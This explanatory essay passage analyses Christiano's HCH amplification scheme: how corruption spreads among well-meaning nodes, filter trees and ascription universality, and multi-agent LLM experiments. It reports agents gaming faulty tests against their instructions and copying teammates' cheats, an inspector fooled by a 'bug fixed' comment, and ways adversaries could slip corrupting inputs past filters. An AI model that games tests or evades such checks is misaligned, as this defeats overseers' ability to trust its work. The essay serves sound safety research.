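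The designers of a low-bandwidth tree must also work out in advance how to split tasks, what corrigibility means precisely, and how to approach difficult philosophical questions. People in a high-bandwidth tree could work out some of this as they went along, using common sense. Saunders therefore describes the low-bandwidth version as people working out how to reason explicitly and an AI learning from the result, rather than an AI learning from people how to reason.

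Limiting how much each node sees makes the tree more secure but less skilled. The tree can be both safe and useful only if some size of view is large enough to give it the skill it needs and small enough to be safe. Saunders wasn't sure that such a size exists. The right size may also depend on the task, since checking a sum needs a much smaller view than judging whether a negotiator is sincere. But if the tree allowed larger views for harder tasks, attackers would have a reason to disguise their inputs as hard tasks.

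The best evidence that small views can support a visual skill comes from a game that Christiano played three times. Two debaters see a picture and disagree about what it shows. One might say it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the left ear. The claims become simpler until the debaters disagree about one pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano found that the honest debater could win quite easily, and took this as a strong sign that a tree could recognise images by following the same claims in reverse.

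The game makes the task easier in one important way, though, because the honest debater has seen the whole picture and knows that the cat's ears are worth mentioning. A low-bandwidth tree would have to find the ears without anyone seeing the whole picture.

Experiments with high-bandwidth people are easier to run, and the research organisation Ought was planning some when Saunders wrote. If people with 15 minutes each can't solve hard problems by splitting them, people who see only ten words can't either. Success would be weaker evidence about low-bandwidth trees, because the subtasks might not split any further. Saunders warns against finding a high-bandwidth tree plausible and then counting Christiano's optimism in its favour, since that optimism mostly concerns the low-bandwidth version. Understanding the difference made Saunders more nervous about the whole approach.

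Saunders thinks the high-bandwidth version could still serve as a stopgap, for limited tasks and a limited time, if nothing better were ready. Christiano thinks it may be possible to make the final distilled model secure by other means, even if the people who supervised its training were not.

### A small core of reasoning

If the impoverished overseer is universal, the simple questions it can answer form what Christiano calls a "core" for reasoning. A lookup table of human answers to those questions, consulted enough times, could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Some core must exist if people are universal, because the set of all questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would be a core. Finding one small enough to be safe is difficult.

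Christiano distinguishes an explicit core, which researchers understand, from a messy one learned from people. He thinks that if amplification works well, each kind has about a 50% chance of being the one used. An explicit core would make the tree much easier to analyse, and probably easier to verify. It would also make Dai's remark about human transistors a description of the plan, because an algorithm could replace the person. Christiano accepted this, and said that any other way of approximating the algorithm would do just as well if it could compete with ordinary machine learning.

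He expects the core to capture how people go about answering deep philosophical questions, not to contain the answers. Dai worried that some of this ability might depend on changes in the brain that nobody can describe. The tree might then improvise an adequate way of learning what its user values, but be worse than people at improving that method later. Good early results would not rule out this later failure.

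Christiano saw no sharp difference between the two stages and noted that a tree could always admit ignorance or hand a question to someone else. Dai replied that knowing when to do so is also a skill. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own mistakes may be hard, but saw no reason to expect consistent overconfidence.

Christiano hoped that, before very powerful AI arrived, researchers would make significant progress towards a core and run experiments showing in detail how complex tasks break into simple ones. He also saw a significant risk that he would become very pessimistic about the "pure" version of his approach. The "messy" version would then be harder to evaluate, because researchers would struggle to predict whether the pure version's problems would matter in practice.

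## Corruption that spreads between well-meaning nodes

The security argument's third premise is that a group is corrigible if all its members are. Limiting each person to small inputs and narrow views can't ensure this, because those limits protect people one at a time. A tree of copies is a kind of society, and human societies often do things that hardly any of their members would have chosen.

The premise can fail in two ways. Ideas can spread through the tree because they are good at spreading, whether or not they are true. Each node can also give a reasonable answer to a reasonable question, but the combined result can be harmful.

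### Ideas that are good at getting passed on

Suppose a node reads an idea that seems worth sharing with its helpers. If each node that reads it asks ten sub-questions and has a 20% chance of mentioning the idea in each, the idea reaches an average of two nodes at the next level, about 1,000 after ten levels, and about a million after twenty. At a 5% chance, each node passes the idea to an average of only 0.5 others, so it soon dies out. The threshold is 10%, or one divided by the number of sub-questions.

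Nodes reword what they pass on, so an idea comes in several versions, and small differences in how well those versions spread compound at each level. If each node carrying one version passes it to two new nodes on average, and each node carrying another passes it to 1.5, the first version outnumbers the second by about 300 to one after twenty levels. The version that spreads most could be an urgent warning, a joke, or an argument that the tree should be working on something else, and nobody has to design it. A version that also includes advice to distrust objections would spread even more. After enough copying, the surviving ideas might behave as if they had goals of their own, even though every node that passed them on meant well.

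Each node has only one parent, so an idea can't multiply on its way up the tree, but it can still reach the root. If each parent repeats it 90% of the time, an idea that starts ten levels down has a 35% chance of reaching the root along a given path. With a thousand nodes carrying the idea, there are many such paths. Voting gives little protection, since copies of one person tend to find the same ideas worth repeating.

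Christiano discusses this danger in *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* (2019). In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarises the argument that selection among ideas in a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people should be much stronger than the evolutionary selection that produced humans, and so could be quite dangerous. That comparison concerns the idealised tree. In a tree with three levels below the root, an idea that doubles at each level reaches only eight nodes at the bottom. But a model distilled over many rounds approximates a much deeper tree, and it might learn to pass an idea on.

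### Two innocent questions that add up to harm

The other kind of failure requires no contagion. Suppose a node that has to advise a user asks one helper "What does the user want?" and another "Which action is best by those values?" The first writes an honest description. The second, who knows nothing else about the user, honestly looks for the action that scores highest on that description.

Together the nodes are maximising a written summary of the user's values, which is close to what corrigibility was supposed to avoid. If the summary leaves out the user's wish to be able to change their mind, the highest-scoring action may be one that prevents them from changing it.

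Adding helpers makes the problem worse. Suppose one plan in a thousand exploits a gap in the description, so that it scores far above every sound plan even though the user would hate it. A node that considers ten plans has a 1% chance of finding one. A tree that considers 1,000 plans has a 63% chance, and one that considers 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it.

Christiano thinks misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so he aims to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation and combine them in ways that add capability without introducing any. He doesn't claim that safe parts are enough to make a system safe. In this example, combining agents this way would mean rewording the second question so that it still mentions the user. The helper would look for something the user would be glad to see done, given how little information the tree has about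 them. The helper can then reply that a plan is strange enough to show to the user first.

Rewording the question helps only partly, because someone still has to break the new question into parts. A natural first part is "What would the user be glad to see?", which brings back the original split one level down. A question in English also only approximates what the asker had in mind. Software teams run into this constantly. A manager explains the whole problem in reasonable detail, and people who want to help still build the wrong thing.

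A tree that avoids optimising hard for a stated target may also lose to a rival that doesn't, since such optimisation is often what makes a system effective. Christiano lists the optimisation that people do deliberately to stay competitive as a possible source of harm, and accepts that they may not be able to align it.

### Rules about what a node may read and run

Some questions might turn a well-meaning node against its user even if no attacker wrote them. A tree explores far more ideas than any person has, and one of them could be a persuasive ideology or a credible threat. For example, a node might run a theorem-proving program to check its assumptions, and the program might return a valid proof that someone will simulate and torture copies of the node unless it gives a certain answer.

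Nobody is known to have encountered a convincing proof of this kind. But a careful person who could see through a bad political argument might find no error in such a proof. A single one would be enough to convert a node, which could then write answers meant to convert its parent.

Narrow channels between nodes would make it harder for a converted node to pass on the argument that converted it. But they would also make the tree less skilled, and they may only slow the argument down. A converted node could split a 300-word argument into thirty ten-word answers, and the first answer only has to make the parent ask for the second.

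Nodes could also refuse whole topics, such as politics and decision theory (the study of rational choice), where threats between copies are a standard puzzle. Wei Dai asked whether people would then have to give up hope of AI helping moral and social progress keep up with technology. He also asked what would happen when a competitor posed the tree a decision-theory problem. The reply on politics was yes, at least until a first, limited system had helped build a better one. Decision theory is harder to set aside, because building the better system may require it.

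A third rule would forbid open-ended searches, such as trying all possible programs to find one that fits some data. People have produced few texts that corrupt a careful reader, which suggests that human thinking is an inefficient way to find them. Blind searches over programs have no similar track record.

Dai pointed out that this rule controls only the searches inside the tree. A rival AI could run the open-ended search itself and find a message that looks harmless but leads some node deep in the tree to write the corrupting question. The reply was that the rules assumed no AI-assisted adversary could reach the tree. So the rules protect the tree only from what it comes across in its own research. This is much less protection than the security argument is meant to establish, and it isn't enough for a tree that reads email or web pages.

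Such rules also weaken the original reason for trusting the tree, which is that it does what a benign person would do. Suppose someone asks a node for the capital of France, and the node knows that answering "42" would save the world. A benign person would answer "42". A rule against this makes the tree more obedient, but the tree no longer does what that person would choose. A model trained on people who follow the rules might learn that the rules always apply, or that they apply only until something important enough comes up, and the training examples may not determine which it learns.

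### Patterns that repair themselves

Another participant in the discussion suggested thinking about attractors, rather than rare trick inputs, when nobody is attacking the tree. An attractor here is a set of messages such that a person who reads one of them tends to write another. Very sad text would be an attractor if it reliably made its readers write more of it.

When a message drifts slightly from an attractor's pattern, the reader's ordinary reactions bring the next message back to it. A display of flashing lights that brainwashes people into passing it on would be a poor attractor, because it would probably stop working as soon as someone copied it inexactly. Better candidates look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature, such as a way of framing a problem that nobody thinks to question, an apparent solution that seems too important not to share, or a seductive conspiracy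 theory.

How long a pattern lasts depends on the chance s that each new message stays within it. The chance that a chain of messages has never left the pattern after d steps is sᵈ. After ten steps, this is 35% if s = 90% and 90% if s = 99%. A single chain is a simplification, since a node's later questions also depend on the answers it has received from the nodes below it.

Trick inputs and attractors need different remedies. Trick inputs are almost impossible to eliminate, but they may never turn up unless someone searches for them. People's own reactions lead to attractors without any search, but changing the system can remove them. For example, using different people with different instructions in the tree might break a pattern that depends on one person's habits. This doesn't answer Dai's objection, though, because an outside adversary would still search for trick inputs.

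Attractors also make it harder for a tree to correct itself. A node that suspects it is stuck in an unproductive way of thinking might ask its copies for arguments that could change its mind. The copies would return whatever they found most compelling, and attractors are compelling almost by definition.

Researchers also pass ideas to one another, and attractors haven't ruined science, which is a fair reason not to despair of the tree. But science involves many kinds of people who can remember their own work for decades, whereas every node in HCH is the same person, who works for a short time and has to fit everything worth keeping into a message.

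### A second tree that reads the transcript

Christiano responds to self-spreading ideas by having the tree check its own work. Every computation leaves a transcript of its questions, sub-questions and answers. A second tree, called the filter, reads the transcript, decides on the most useful way to test whether it is a problem, and applies that test. If the test finds a problem, the system returns a special symbol, ⟂, instead of the answer.

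Suppose a tree that defends a computer network recommends switching off the activity logs to save storage, and nothing in the transcript looks hostile. The filter's first step might produce the test "Would this make it harder for the owners to see what the system has done?", and the second step would answer yes. Looking for a test first lets the filter use knowledge that the original tree never considered. This matters because a bad recommendation may score very well on the original tree's own measures.

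The filter also treats helpers' answers as text that an attacker might have written, whereas a parent in the original tree trusts them.

Shah estimates how much this helps against random failure. Suppose a computation of a certain size becomes malicious with probability ε, and a check needs k times as much computation, so that it fails with probability kε. The system runs the check three times and takes the majority verdict, which reduces the chance that something malicious gets through to around

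k²ε².

With ε = 0.1% and k = 5, the estimate is 0.0025%, forty times lower than ε. At the same ε, the estimate is no better than ε if k is above about 32. The formula is rough. Two of three independent checks fail with a probability of about 3k²ε², but their failure does harm only if the transcript was malicious.

The vote works better here than in Christiano's earlier approval scheme because the question "Is there a problem?" has only two answers, so good copies can agree exactly. But all three checks use the same transcript, so the formula doesn't cover a transcript that corrupts its readers.

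### Knowing whatever the other computation knows

The filter relies on the hope that a computation that tries to break the tree must in some sense "know" why its attempt could work, so a filter that knows everything the computation knows would know this too. Knowing everything the computation knows is a much stricter requirement than the universality in the security argument, which concerns only how competent a large enough number of copies could become. Christiano calls the stricter property ascription universality.

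Suppose a program writes a story by copying a passage from an obscure book. An overseer far cleverer than the program could still miss the plagiarism, because it can't search every book. But an ascription-universal overseer would know where the passage came from, because that fact is somewhere in the program's workings.

The formal definition compares three sets of expectations. E belongs to an outside observer, E₁ to the checker, and E₂ is a set of beliefs ascribed to the computation under examination. The checker "dominates" the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

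E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, their best estimate of X is the estimate they expect the checker to have. Suppose a program designs a computer chip, and X is the chance that the chip has a hidden backdoor. If the observer learns that the checker puts this chance at 2% and the program's beliefs imply 90%, the observer's estimate should be 2%.

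An ascription-universal checker dominates any beliefs that a reasonable method could ascribe to the computation, including beliefs the computation would never report. A method is unreasonable if the method itself does the hard work of finding the answers. For example, a program that always prints "yes" answers correctly when asked whether Fermat's last theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to say that the program believes the theorem.

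The definition relies on the observer's trust because no checker can be more accurate than every computation on every question. For example, if one program outputs "P = NP" and another outputs "P ≠ NP", one of them is right, but an observer has no reason to trust either. A fixed checker also can't dominate every computation, since someone could always build a more sophisticated computation. The checker is therefore allowed to examine the computation and is given somewhat more resources than the computation had.

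Those extra resources lead to a regress. The filter is also a tree of people, so self-spreading ideas can arise there too, and it needs checking as well. If each check uses five times the resources of whatever it checks, three layers of checks use 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 times the resources of the original computation, and the last layer is still unchecked.

Christiano tries to avoid this by defining the filter and the filtered tree in terms of each other. The filter sends its questions to a filtered tree, in which every sub-answer must pass its own filter. Because the people underneath are benign, he hopes that only a small part of any computation can be malicious, and that a filtered tree too small to contain the malicious part can still detect it.

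This works only if it takes fewer people to recognise a malicious pattern than to sustain one. The security argument needs a similar gap between the simplest attack and the simplest questions. Shah admits to a poor understanding of this part of the proposal and wants a concrete example of how malicious optimisation could arise among people who read only inputs that are safe for them. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the gap exists.

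The definition also conflicts with giving each node a small view. An observer can trust a checker over themselves on every question only if the checker knows everything the observer knows. A tree whose people see only ten words at a time has lost some of that knowledge, perhaps including how to understand French. Christiano suggests judging such a tree from the standpoint of someone with the same limits. He thinks this is probably acceptable, but finds it hard to say how anyone would know that this standpoint was good enough.

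A checker can also be trusted when it is wrong. Shah notes that it could satisfy the definition by giving convincing but invalid arguments. Fixing this would require restricting what people read and relying on the filter itself, which makes the reasoning somewhat circular.

Some dangers may involve no beliefs. Hubinger imagines a system that searches for ways to betray its overseers during training. Training then compresses the results into something like a lookup table, which has no beliefs to ascribe, so the checker would have to dominate the whole training process. The same applies to a joke or a frightening story that spreads without any plan. Christiano addresses selection effects by applying the definition to the whole selection process, which in a large tree means understanding the history of everything that nodes passed on.

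### What one faulty agent does to a team

Small-scale experiments on teams of language models test parts of this account. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so it would make subtle mistakes or inserted errors directly into its messages. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging text, and the agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are several generations old.

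The systems had three kinds of structure. In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat one, all the agents talk to each other. In a hierarchical one, an agent at the top hears from several others. On a 100-point scale, average performance fell by 23.7 points in the linear systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 5.5 in the hierarchical ones. The paper's conclusion reports larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors, and doesn't explain the difference. Each kind of structure had only two systems, so other features may have affected the ranking.

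An HCH tree may not share this advantage, even though it looks hierarchical. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to an agent at the top that sees several answers to the same sub-task. A basic HCH tree gives each sub-question to only one copy, so the path from a bottom-level node to the root is closer to a linear system unless the designers add voting at every level.

Faulty agents did more damage when they gave the instructions. MetaGPT, a programming system, scored 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, and a second system showed a similar gap. This suggests that corruption near the root of a tree is worse than its effect on one answer would imply, because a corrupted parent also writes the questions for every node below it.

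Huang and colleagues tested two ways of checking messages between agents. One let every agent challenge what it received, and the other added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In one linear system, a faulty agent reduced the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. Using both measures together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

This is encouraging for the idea of a filter, but the inspector had an easier job than such a filter would. Its instructions were sound, and it was looking for bugs, not arguments aimed at it. Even so, one of these systems noticed an error in a piece of code, then accepted the same code after someone added a comment saying the bug was fixed. A transcript written by a malicious computation could contain many such comments.

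### Cheating that teammates copy

The faulty agents in those experiments made mistakes, but the study didn't examine whether the others began to behave like them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined this in 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to fit the test anyway.

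Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier work, in which a program had labelled each piece "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. This resembles the failure that starts with two innocent questions, because an accurate statement about the scoring led some agents to pursue the score instead of the task.

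Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But how the models rank may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

To study how cheating spreads, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and none of the work was labelled. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

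Warnings helped if they came early enough. When a teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still cheated after seeing an accepted one.

Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats in the record cheated anyway. The rejected code still showed these agents how to pass the test. Vaid suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread. Christiano's filter does something similar, since a parent receives ⟂ and never reads the rejected answer. These results are a good reason to prefer that design over passing on a bad answer with a warning.

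An HCH tree also has fewer routes for this kind of copying, because its nodes don't share a record of each other's work. A node sees only its parent's question and its own helpers' answers. Each node also starts fresh, which seems to reduce copying. When the same agent moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

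The experiments may still understate the danger to a tree in other ways. The cheat was one known trick on one kind of task, and it had not been selected for its ability to spread. Distillation also gives the tree something like a shared record, because every answer that passes the checks can become training data for the model used at every node in the next round. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a training set would do lasting harm.
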